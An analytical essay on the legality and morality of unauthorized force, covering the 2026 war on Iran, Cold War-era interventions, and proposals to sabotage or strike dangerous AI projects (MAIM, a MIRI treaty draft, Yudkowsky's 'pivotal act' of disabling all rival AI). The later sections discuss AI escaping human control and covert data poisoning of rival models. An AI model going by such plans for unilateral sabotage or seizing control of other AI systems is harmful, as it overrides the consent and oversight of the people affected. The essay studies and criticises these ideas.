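Gareth Evans, who had co-chaired the commission that introduced the Responsibility to Protect, asked whether the war could be morally legitimate. In *When Is an Illegal War Morally Defensible?*, published in Project Syndicate on 4 March 2026, he treated the attack's illegality as beyond dispute. He then applied the conditions he thought had persuaded sceptics over Kosovo. The intervening states there had acted out of genuine concern for civilians and used proportionate, effective force that did more good than harm. They had also treated the law as something that mattered and given credible reasons for making an exception.

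Evans estimated that Iran's government had killed tens of thousands of protesters in January, and compared the massacre with those in Rwanda and the Balkans. He thought that perhaps most Iranians welcomed the first strikes. But he could not believe that Trump or Netanyahu was acting for human rights, and in his view both had treated international law with contempt. He also saw no plan for ending the war with a clear gain, and doubted that air power could produce a better government. He concluded that the war had not met the conditions.

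His picture of Kosovo is rather generous, since NATO's motives were mixed and most of the killing happened after it started bombing. The war on Iran would still fail a more realistic version of the test. The commission Evans co-chaired required only that relieving suffering be the *primary* purpose, and Rubinstein's statement lists the war's objectives as destroying Iran's missiles, missile production, navy and other security infrastructure, and keeping it from getting nuclear weapons.

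Dunlap argues the opposite. Besides relying on the continuing conflict and the broader idea of imminence, he suggests that the January massacre may have created one of the rare situations in which states can intervene on humanitarian grounds without the Council's authorization. He cites Kosovo and the British government's long-standing legal view. But Britain's conditions allow force only to relieve suffering, and only when there is no other practicable way to save lives. The massacre had taken place weeks earlier. Bombing warships and missile factories might weaken the government responsible, but it would not directly protect demonstrators from the police.

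Dunlap presents his three justifications as independent but adds that several may "coalesce into a mutually supporting whole". NATO also relied on a combination of factors in 1999. Combining justifications is a problem because their requirements differ. A humanitarian rescue must stop when the victims are safe, while a war of self-defence may continue until the attacker can no longer attack. A government that pleads both can therefore justify further fighting by citing whichever purpose is unfinished.

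### How the claims held up

The heaviest fighting ended in April, but direct talks in Islamabad that month produced no settlement. On 13 April the United States began to blockade Iranian ports. It suspended the blockade on 18 June under a memorandum meant to prepare a peace agreement. The two sides nevertheless exchanged strikes for several days before agreeing to stop on 28 June (The Straits Times' *Iran, US agree to halt attacks and renew talks* (2026)). The memorandum then collapsed, partly over shipping through Hormuz, and the United States resumed the blockade on 13 July. Expert's *Трамп отказывается от сделки с Ираном, а Тегеран готовится прорвать блокаду США*, a Russian magazine article, describes further limited strikes in October and November, and reports that on 1 December Trump said he no longer wanted any deal. Two days later he said the blockade was crippling Iran without any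 need for military force (Al Bayan's *ترامب* (2026)).

The main stated purpose of the attacks was to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. There is no public evidence that it has one, and the bombing damaged the facilities it would use. But in November 2026 the IAEA still could not say where the 440.9 kilograms were, or account for about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium. In September the agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, as The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports. Iran now argues that it need not accept full inspections while the United States threatens to attack it. Before June 2025 governments could check most claims about the declared stockpile against inspectors' reports. They now depend largely on intelligence and satellite pictures, so any new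 claim that Iran is close to a bomb will be harder to test.

Trump's letter to Congress also gave the free flow of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz as a reason for attacking, according to New Kerala's *Precision strikes against Iran to protect US interests* (2026). The strait was open when he gave the order, but nine months later Iranian forces were reporting ships striking mines there almost every day. This shows that attacking before Iran became stronger did not prevent the harm Rubio had warned of, though he could fairly answer that it also proves how dangerous Iran's conventional weapons were.

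Trump claimed to have achieved "the ultimate regime change" by killing two sets of leaders, but he was negotiating with a third (Arab News' *Qatari delegation visits Tehran for talks, Iranian official says*), and the Islamic Republic remained in power. Ordinary Iranians, whom the attacks were supposed to help on humanitarian grounds, were paying 85.8 per cent more for consumer goods in November than a year earlier (The Times of Israel's *'Break the blockade'*).

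By December the attackers had not shown that the war met Evans's condition of doing more good than harm, and no one can say how far Iran would have rebuilt its programme without it. The war's results do not determine whether the attack was lawful in February, because a state has to justify force on what it knows when it acts.

By contrast, it has become easier to claim that the conflict is continuing. Because Iran and the United States were exchanging fire in the autumn of 2026, American lawyers could describe each new strike as part of the same war. Under Rubinstein's argument, a strike requires no new threat, and without a peace agreement the permission to strike has no end date.

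## Why some unlawful interventions were tolerated and others condemned

Governments judged similar acts differently long before the attack on Iran. Between 1971 and 1990, states sent troops into four countries where large numbers of civilians were dying. None of these interventions had Security Council authorization, and reactions ranged from repeated condemnation to official praise.

### East Pakistan, 1971

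Pakistan then had two parts, with India between them. In December 1970 the Awami League, a party from the east, won a majority in the national assembly. The army refused to give it power, jailed its leader, Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, and in March 1971 began killing civilians in the east. Estimates of the dead range from about 300,000 to three million, and about ten million people fled to India. India supported Bengali guerrillas and sent its own troops across the border in November. Pakistan bombed Indian airfields on 3 December.

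The next day India's ambassador, Samar Sen, defended his country at the UN Security Council's *Sixteen Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1971). He called the influx of refugees a form of aggression, because it strained India's finances and society much as an invasion would. He admitted that Indian troops had entered Pakistan, but said they had gone to silence guns that were shelling Indian villages. He also said India had "the purest of motives", to rescue the people of East Bengal.

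The US ambassador, George Bush, found no justification for India crossing the border. He pointed out that Pakistan had accepted an American proposal for both armies to pull back and India had not. According to the United Nations' *Political and security questions*, India had also refused to let UN refugee officials work on its side of the border, arguing that it was not stopping anyone from going home. The UN, however, had done little about the killing. Secretary-General U Thant warned the Security Council in July, but it did not meet on the crisis until December.

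The Soviet Union, which had signed a friendship treaty with India that August, vetoed an American draft demanding a ceasefire and withdrawal. Eleven Council members had voted for it. The Council then passed the matter to the General Assembly under *Uniting for peace*, and on 7 December the Assembly made the same demand by 104 votes to 11, with 10 abstentions. India fought on until the Pakistani army in the east surrendered on 16 December.

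American policy during the 1971 war had little to do with the law. The Wire's *A Diplomatic Narrative of the 1971 War* links it to Pakistan's help in arranging Henry Kissinger's secret trip to Beijing, and notes that the US consul in Dhaka had reported the massacres to Washington.

Indian troops left within months, and the new state of Bangladesh joined the UN in 1974. Its admission was probably not "a form of absolution" for India, a possibility that the New York University lawyer Thomas Franck raises in *When, If Ever, May States Deploy Military Force Without Prior Security Council Authorization?* (2001). When the UN Security Council debated an earlier application, Belgium said that the Charter's five conditions for membership were exhaustive, and none of them concerns how a state became independent.

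### Uganda and Cambodia, 1979

In October 1978 the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin, whose government had killed perhaps 300,000 people, seized a strip of northern Tanzania and declared it annexed. Tanzania drove his army out, then advanced with Ugandan exiles and took the capital, Kampala, in April 1979. President Julius Nyerere described two separate wars, in which Tanzania answered an invasion and Ugandans removed a tyrant. Self-defence was a good justification for driving out Amin's army, but hardly for overthrowing his government.

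Neither the Security Council nor the General Assembly censured Tanzania. Nigeria and Sudan criticized it at an African summit that July, but other states quickly accepted the new government in Kampala.

Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978, took Phnom Penh two weeks later and drove out the Khmer Rouge, under whose rule more than 1.5 million people had died. Vietnam described two wars, one in which it was repelling Khmer Rouge raids on its villages and another in which Cambodians were rising against their own rulers. Governments rejected this argument, although it was almost exactly the one Nyerere had made about Tanzania's invasion of Uganda.

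NZPA-Reuter's *Moscow block U.N. action on Kampuchea* reports that thirteen of the fifteen Security Council members voted in January 1979 for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of foreign forces. The Soviet Union vetoed the text, and only Czechoslovakia also voted against it. France told the Council that it would be extremely dangerous to accept that a detestable regime justified foreign intervention. The UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (1979) lists Bangladesh, which owed its independence partly to an invasion, as one of the sponsors.

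In February China attacked Vietnam. Five South-East Asian states then proposed a draft resolution, preserved in UN Security Council records, that regretted both invasions, but the Soviet Union vetoed that too. Assembly for Peace's *Responses to Use of Force Situations* records that in November the General Assembly called for the immediate withdrawal of all foreign forces from Cambodia. The vote was 91 to 21. For about a decade the Assembly kept Cambodia's seat for the Khmer Rouge or a coalition that included them.

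The clearest difference between Vietnam's intervention in Cambodia and Tanzania's in Uganda is that Vietnam was a Soviet ally whose neighbours feared it, and China and the United States wanted to contain it. Amin had few friends apart from Libya, which sent troops to save him. Vietnam's long occupation cannot explain the first vote, which took place about a week after Phnom Penh fell. Franck notes that Vietnam offered the UN little evidence of Khmer Rouge atrocities, perhaps because it was installing a former Khmer Rouge commander as the new ruler, but Tanzania did not base its case on atrocities either.

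### Liberia and approval afterwards

In August 1990 a committee of five members of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) sent a Nigerian-led force into Liberia's civil war. The committee said it wanted to stop the killing of civilians and prepare for elections. Burkina Faso objected that the committee had no power to intervene in a member state. Charles Taylor, the rebel leader who held most of the country, fought the force when it landed.

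The Council's president commended ECOWAS in January 1991. In November 1992 the Council unanimously repeated the praise and imposed an arms embargo on Liberia. Franck describes the Council's later support as retroactive authorization, and cites a similar endorsement for Sierra Leone in 1998. This reading is generous, because the 1997 resolution he quotes notes the efforts of ECOWAS "with appreciation" but does not describe its 1990 entry into Liberia as lawful.

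The war in Liberia lasted until 1996 and the intervention force itself looted and killed civilians, so quick success does not explain the Security Council's approval. It probably mattered more that Liberia had no functioning government to complain, that no permanent member wanted to protect Taylor, and that the larger powers were relieved someone else had sent troops. A state that intervenes and hopes for approval afterwards can rarely count on all three conditions.

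### States as a jury

Franck argued that these varied reactions followed a pattern, with the UN's political bodies acting as "global juries". They keep the general ban on force but look at the facts of each breach to decide how severely to treat it. Criminal justice sometimes works in a similar way. In 1884 English judges upheld the law against murder by convicting two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy, but the Crown reduced their death sentences to six months in prison because of their desperate situation.

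Franck (2003), in *The Use of Force in International Law*, puts the burden of proof on the state that used force. That state must show extreme necessity, honest motives, proportionate means and reasonable aims. A state that claims to have prevented an attack must show that the attack was imminent and would have crippled its defences, and one that claims to have rescued people must have "clean hands". States can make their case before the International Court, regional bodies and world opinion, but Franck expected the Security Council and General Assembly to do most of the judging. Other governments would then judge the act after it happened, as the public does in Oren Gross's theory of public ratification.

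Franck admitted that the governments judging an intervention are not all disinterested, but thought most respond to clear evidence. The reactions to Ukraine and Iran make that doubtful. Just Security points out that Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Australia voted for a General Assembly resolution supporting Ukraine in the week before the February 2026 attack on Iran. None of the five called that attack unlawful on the day it began. Conversely, another Just Security article notes that some governments that condemned the attack on Iran had not condemned Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

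The states that judge an intervention also have no power to punish a strong state. After the United States invaded Grenada in 1983, it vetoed condemnation in the Security Council, and the General Assembly deplored the invasion by 108 votes to 9. President Reagan said the vote "didn't upset my breakfast at all". Chandler's *International Justice* argues that humanitarian intervention ends the legal equality of states because it limits the sovereignty of countries like Yugoslavia and extends that of NATO's members. Franck replied that even a superpower needs other states' help against terrorism, disease and nuclear proliferation, and will lose that help if it repeatedly uses force alone. Losing it would do real harm, but the harm may come too late to affect the decision to invade.

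The philosopher Thomas Pogge objects in *Power v. Truth* that Franck would have states condone violations of the Charter for as long as its text remains unrevised. Franck answered that rigid insistence on an outdated text would bring the law into greater disrespect. But his theory makes it hard to say when UN organs have misjudged an intervention, since he wrote, admitting a slight overstatement, that the Charter "is what the principal organs do". He still thought the General Assembly had misjudged the intervention in Cambodia, a conclusion he could reach only by appealing to a moral standard independent of the Assembly's votes.

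Franck also classes too many interventions as tolerated. In 2001 he described the response to India's intervention as a "light reprimand", and by 2003 he had listed the intervention among the uses of force the UN system had condoned, although 104 states had voted for a ceasefire and withdrawal. He treats a failed attempt to condemn an intervention as a sign of tolerance, but the vote on Kosovo does not support that inference.

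### Comparing the cases

The table covers the main cases of unauthorized action. "Third parties" here means civilians and states outside the dispute. "Reversible" refers only to the act itself, because any deaths it caused are permanent.

| Case | Danger alleged | Evidence shown beforehand | Alternatives tried | Support sought | Harm to third parties | Reversible? | Reaction | Later approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
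| Cuba, 1962 | Soviet missiles | Photographs, shown to allies | Public warnings | Regional vote, won | Interference with shipping; risk of nuclear war | Yes | Regional support; no UN verdict | None |
| *Torrey Canyon*, 1967 | Oil pollution | Oil already ashore | Salvage, detergent | None known | Slight | No | No protest | Treaty for later cases |
| East Pakistan, 1971 | Massacres, refugees, shelling | Refugees and press reports | Diplomacy, but India refused UN offers | Soviet backing | Civilian deaths as the war spread west | Partly | 104 states sought withdrawal | Bangladesh admitted; no ruling on force |
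| Cambodia, 1978–79 | Border raids | Raids; little on massacres | Offer of border talks | Soviet backing | Refugees in Thailand | Partly | Condemned | None |
| Uganda, 1979 | Invasion of Tanzania | Open invasion | African mediation, which failed | None from the UN | Civilian deaths in Uganda | Partly | UN silence; some African criticism | New government recognized |
| Osirak, 1981 | Future Iraqi bomb | Disputed | Diplomacy with France | None | One French civilian killed | No | Unanimous condemnation | None |
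| Liberia, 1990 | Killing in civil war | War widely reported | Regional mediation | ECOWAS, divided | Civilian deaths, looting | Yes | Little protest | Council praise |
| Kosovo, 1999 | Killings, expulsions | Monitors' reports | Negotiations | NATO, but no UN vote | About 500 civilians killed | No | Divided; condemnation failed | Council dealt only with the aftermath |
| Iraq, 2003 | Banned weapons | Detailed but largely wrong | Inspections, cut short | Council vote, abandoned | Very many civilian deaths | No | Wide opposition; no UN condemnation | Council dealt only with the aftermath |
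| al-Kibar, 2007 | Secret reactor | None in public | Request for an American strike | United States, which declined to bomb | Unconfirmed deaths | No | Near silence | None |
| Syria, 2018 | Chemical attacks | Disputed; inspectors not yet there | Sanctions, diplomacy | Allies | Few reported | No | Divided; condemnation failed | None |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Alleged genocide | None credible | Demands for new security treaties | None from the UN | Very many civilian deaths; higher food prices | No | 141 states condemned it | None |
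| Iran, 2026 | Iranian attack, future bomb | Disputed | Inconclusive talks | None from the UN | Iranian retaliation on Gulf states; shipping disrupted | No | Lawyers critical, many allies lenient | None |

Reactions were often milder when other states could see the evidence for themselves. Nobody doubted that oil was reaching Cornwall or that Amin had invaded Tanzania. But India won few votes at the UN even though ten million refugees had crossed its border, and Israel met almost no protest over bombing al-Kibar even though it had published no evidence beforehand.

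In these cases, the Council rarely approved an intervention afterwards, so a government that acted expecting later approval would usually have been wrong.

Whether an act could be reversed seems to have made little difference to how governments reacted. The UN did not approve the Cuban quarantine, even though the United States could have called it off in an hour. Nobody protested the bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*, which was irreversible. Reversibility may still matter a great deal to whether an action is wise.

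Alliance politics explains many of the reactions at least as well as any principle does, above all the contrast between Uganda and Cambodia. But the United States voted to condemn Israel in 1981, and most non-aligned governments voted for India's withdrawal in 1971, although India had helped to found their movement. Many of those governments had restive regions of their own and did not want outsiders helping them secede. Self-interest therefore gave them a reason to defend the same rule for everyone, and it is impossible to tell from their votes whether they acted on principle or interest.

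The table also makes the cases look more comparable than they are. Thirteen cases and eight features offer some support for almost any theory. The cases are famous mostly because people argued about them, so the table probably exaggerates how often governments protest. When France removed the self-proclaimed emperor of the Central African Empire in 1979, for example, Franck records only "benign silence". The table also omits all cases in which states held back from intervening, including Rwanda in 1994. The cases are not independent either, since Russia had years to study the arguments over Kosovo before it invaded Ukraine.

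How well an intervention appears to have turned out also depends on how much of the aftermath one considers. Milton Obote returned to power in Uganda in 1980, the year after Tanzania overthrew Idi Amin, and over the next five years his army may have killed as many people as Amin's had.

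## Proposals for emergency action against dangerous AI projects

Since about 2022, researchers and technology executives have discussed action comparable to the cases above against whoever is building dangerous artificial intelligence. Most of them worry about *superintelligence*, AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They fear that its builder could dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and cause human extinction. In an emergency AI action, one state, firm or small group would try to stop or control advanced AI everywhere, without the consent of those affected. The main proposals would give this role to a rival state, a member of a treaty coalition, or an AI developer.

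### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed. If only one government had it, that government might develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might disable other countries' nuclear forces. A careless government might lose control of it, which would endanger its rivals just as much. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, and the threat would discourage everyone from racing ahead. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

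The threatened measures escalate in severity. A state would start with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres. The most severe measure is wider hostilities against targets unconnected with AI.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state would act before its rival finished the AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call the threat self-defence because, they argue, a bid for dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war.

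*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM both as a prediction of what states would do anyway and as a policy they should adopt. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the two and breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks it about 60 per cent likely that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then about 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three steps hold.

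The figures are one researcher's guesses, and his second step counts only attacks, so it leaves out a Chinese threat that succeeded without one. Still, the estimate is a useful check on the claim that states would behave this way anyway. The claim matters because a government could treat a prediction as permission, a risk that also arose with the 2001 report on the Responsibility to Protect.

### Would the threat work?

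AI improves gradually, so a dangerous advance may be harder to recognize than a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney ask in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* where China should draw a red line if the United States approaches superintelligence in small steps. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

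The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, doubts that this line would help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that a recursion is about the last point at which anyone could react, and that it might move too fast for a response. An earlier line would be hard to place, because a model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, and developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do.

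Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that vague threats can deter too. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. If talks fail, an early act of sabotage would show a rival that it had crossed a line. But the same essay says that MAIM does not depend on anyone being able to attribute the sabotage. Anonymous sabotage may slow a project, but a government that doesn't know who was responsible or why can hardly know whose demands to meet.

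Dangerous projects may also be hard to detect or assess, which is the main subject of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state might hide its data centres or spread the work over many sites. Even if it worked in the open, other states might misjudge what its AI could do. An AI's capabilities are probably even harder to judge from outside than the purpose of a building such as al-Kibar.

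MIRI also finds the proposal circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say the threat of attack would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects, that most laboratories have lax security, and that the largest data centres give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. They also argue that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is partly right, but committing to early sabotage gives a government more occasions to act on bad intelligence.

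MIRI expects sabotage mostly to delay a project, because a developer can restart training from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects and both kept going. Peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities had similarly modest effects. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, add that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having someone wreck it. It may therefore keep going and hope that the sabotage fails.

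Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that pressed on would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow the project down. Its refusal to negotiate would also confirm its hostile intentions, and others could then "justifiably consider sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not say what these steps are, but once sabotage has failed, the remaining ones presumably include war.

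Critics fear war most. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of such a response. Hendrycks and Khoja think an unmanaged race would be worse, since a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright preventive war. They want governments to discuss red lines, agree on ways to verify each other's activities, and avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that they alarm rivals.

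Delaney suggests that governments that wanted MAIM to work might meet this last request by building data centres far from other critical infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and by forgoing the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was happening inside. Few governments seem likely to agree to this, not least because weak security would also make theft easier.

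MIRI would keep some form of deterrence but set the red line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which are easier to monitor than a model's abilities. That would mean preventing the most advanced AI rather than policing its development, and it would delay some of AI's benefits.

### Force under a treaty

MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had already called for a treaty of this kind in Time magazine. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) urged governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips, including those of their own militaries, and to make immediate agreements to stop the work from moving abroad. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement broke the ban, signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

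In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft published in November 2025, four MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and supervise runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also track AI chips and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

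The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and presumes that any unauthorized project that breaks the training limits is aiming for it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A country that secretly trained a new model on that scale would therefore be presumed to be pursuing superintelligence, even if it only intended to build a better chatbot. This gives the coalition a much clearer red line than MAIM has, but it also treats many ordinary projects as mortal threats.

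Article XII permits "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. A member may take them if it has credible evidence that someone is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or intends to do so imminently. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in urgent cases, the member must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may not use the action as a pretext for seizing territory or regime change. It must also publish a statement, as soon as security permits, that names the targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members agree not to retaliate.

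Much of this resembles the lists of conditions that followed Kosovo. The public statement improves on most of them because it commits the attacker to an aim that others can compare with its conduct. Scher and colleagues say they made the threat of force explicit to make it a better deterrent and harder to misuse.

The draft's weak point is again who decides. A member can attack a suspected site without anyone's permission, but inspecting one requires consensus in the coalition's Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. If one of them refused to approve an inspection, the other could still bomb the site on its own reading of the evidence, provided it could claim that nothing else would work. The draft presumably allows unilateral attacks for emergencies in which there is no time to consult, but it does not confine them to such emergencies.

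The Executive Council must review every Protective Action afterwards. If it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can impose extra monitoring, require the offender to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against the offender. But the Council decides by consensus, so either founding member, unlike smaller members, could apparently block a finding against itself, much as a permanent member can in the Security Council.

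States that never joined would be worse off still. Members would deny them the chips needed for advanced AI and could attack them on the same grounds as they could attack each other. Only members can start the dispute procedure, so an outsider that thought it had been bombed by mistake would have no right to a hearing under the agreement. A member may withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and Article XII continues to apply to it.

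The authors reason that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, so the agreement cannot let any country opt out. This is consistent if they are right about the danger, but a government that disagreed would face attack for breaking a rule it had never accepted. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter as authority to act against outsiders, and its precedents include the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in June 2025. The authors concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

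### Pivotal acts

Before he called for a treaty, Yudkowsky considered what a single developer might do with its own powerful AI. In this debate, a "pivotal act" is one large act that changes humanity's course, usually by forcing all other advanced AI projects to stop.

Yudkowsky assumes that several groups will be able to build dangerous AI within months of one another. In his view, building a safe system does little good if a careless competitor builds an unsafe one soon afterwards, so a careful developer has to use its system to stop the others. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He has called this unrealistic, and uses it to indicate how drastic the act would have to be. Having an AI improve public debate, by contrast, would not stop a rival laboratory "from destroying the world six months later". In a passage quoted in Critch's *Pivotal outcomes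 and pivotal processes*, he concludes that there are "no pivotal weak acts".

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky says he would accept an AI that completed a pivotal task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing over a billion people. He thinks the likely alternative is that everyone dies. Accepting that risk may make sense to someone who shares his belief. Scher and colleagues argue from a risk of extinction as low as 10 per cent, and at that level it looks reckless. In either case, the developer would be imposing the risk on billions of people who had not agreed to it.

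Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, thought the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. He argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that institutions damage themselves by adopting the aim of forcibly shutting down all other projects. In a reply to a reader, he said a project capable of such an act would trigger "a lot of fear and panic" in other laboratories and institutions. Rivals might respond by working faster or more secretly, which would create the race the plan was supposed to end.

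If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right about how states behave, Critch's objection is stronger than it was in 2022. A company known to be preparing to disable everyone else's AI would be an obvious target for foreign sabotage, and its own government might well seize it first. Secrecy would reduce both dangers but would also prevent outsiders from checking whether the company's AI was safe enough to use.

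The reader had complained that Critch never showed that acting unilaterally is harder than getting the major governments to act together effectively. The complaint is fair, since cooperation may fail too. Critch's alternative is for many people and institutions to change course through many separate acts. Critch admits that this takes more coordination, but thinks it may be more practical and involve less extreme risks. Critics of the cooperative approach reply that governments should first try to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, because that ought to be far easier. They may be right to doubt governments, but a secret plan by one company would be just as likely to provoke its rivals.

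### What governments have said and done

As of late 2026, no government appears to have publicly claimed a right to sabotage or attack a foreign AI project because the project itself was dangerous. The United States has tried to slow China's progress mainly by restricting exports of advanced chips. In 2025 MIRI asked why there was no sign of states going further. States may have acted covertly, but a simpler explanation is that most governments do not yet believe superintelligence threatens their survival.

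The United States and China have begun to discuss the dangers of AI. In 2024 they agreed to limit AI's control over nuclear weapons. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange was due by November.

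The channel resembles the hotlines that Scher and colleagues list among the steps governments could take immediately. It might let one government ask the other about an alarming event before reacting. But it is much more limited than the treaty they propose, which depends on limits on training, inspections and an agreed procedure for using force.

Data centres have already been attacked, though for other reasons. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres that provided commercial cloud computing in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, disrupting banking and other online services. Iran was retaliating for the American and Israeli attack on it and did not claim to be stopping a dangerous AI project.

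The strikes support Hendrycks and Khoja's view that large data centres are vulnerable. They also show how easily the damage can spread to people outside the dispute. A centre that trains a dangerous model might also serve banks or hospitals, and Article XII requires members to minimize harm to civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

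## Would the precedents cover an emergency AI action?

Suppose intelligence officers in State A learn that a company in State B is six weeks from finishing training a new AI system. Some of A's experts see a one-in-five chance that the system will escape human control and kill everyone. Others put the chance close to zero. Both states have nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council, and they have been racing for years to build the most capable AI. A has not yet raised the matter with B.

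A's government considers three responses. It could bomb the data centre, secretly corrupt the company's training data so that the system is useless, or use its own most powerful AI to disable every other advanced AI project in the world. The third would be a "pivotal act" of the kind Yudkowsky has described.

### Self-defence needs an attacker

A would probably claim self-defence, as the United States and Israel did over Iran. But Article 51 requires an armed attack, and B is not attacking anyone. If the system did escape, B's government would not have ordered what it did, and B's own people would be among the dead. Some governments claim self-defence against armed groups that act without a state's orders, so A might argue that an escaped AI could also count as an attacker. But six weeks before the system is finished, nothing yet exists that could have decided to attack. Even the *Tallinn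 Manual*'s broad test requires an attacker that is clearly committed to launching an armed attack.

The closest published analysis is *“Attacking” Big Data*, by the American lawyers Corn and Jensen (2023), who also summarized their conclusions in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They considered whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI research. They think China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not answer it in self-defence. Their analysis concerns ordinary competition for military and economic advantage. Extinction is a far graver danger, as A could point out, but the gravity of a danger does not make it an armed attack.

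Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, since they regard a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war. They add that sabotage can be a proportionate response because such dominance might defeat nuclear deterrence. In their scenario, B at least has a hostile purpose, but they assume that B will control its AI and use it to dominate others, whereas A is afraid that B will lose control of it. A may fear both outcomes, but it needs separate evidence for each. Even the fear of dominance would do little to justify sabotage legally, since Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) themselves describe the sabotage as "preventive", and preventive force without the Council's authorization has little legal support.

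### Sabotage below the level of force

On this analysis the air strike would be unlawful, but secretly corrupting the data might not be. Corn and Jensen conclude in their Lieber Institute summary that such "data poisoning" is unlikely to count as a use of force, so A would not need to plead self-defence. Many lawyers think the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges was a use of force, but no state has said so.

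The main limit is the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another in matters that state is free to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen say much depends on the outcome the saboteur intends. They think a carefully designed operation might break no rule, though they stress that they are not recommending one. Their reasoning helps a state that wants to slow a competitor more than it helps A, which wants to stop a project that B has chosen to allow.

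A might also violate B's sovereignty just by entering its networks. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes how governments disagree about this. France and the 55-member African Union say that any unauthorized access is unlawful. Most Western states say a violation requires physical damage, a loss of function or interference with the work of government. Poisoned data may cause no visible harm for months. Britain does not accept that a separate rule of sovereignty yet applies in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided committing itself.

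Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the French and African view, partly because governments now want to protect their own AI. Britain and the United States have kept the rules loose so that their agencies can enter foreign networks, which leaves them no clear legal basis for objecting if someone secretly corrupts their own models. If A relies on the same loose reading to sabotage B, A will find it hard to object when B does the same.

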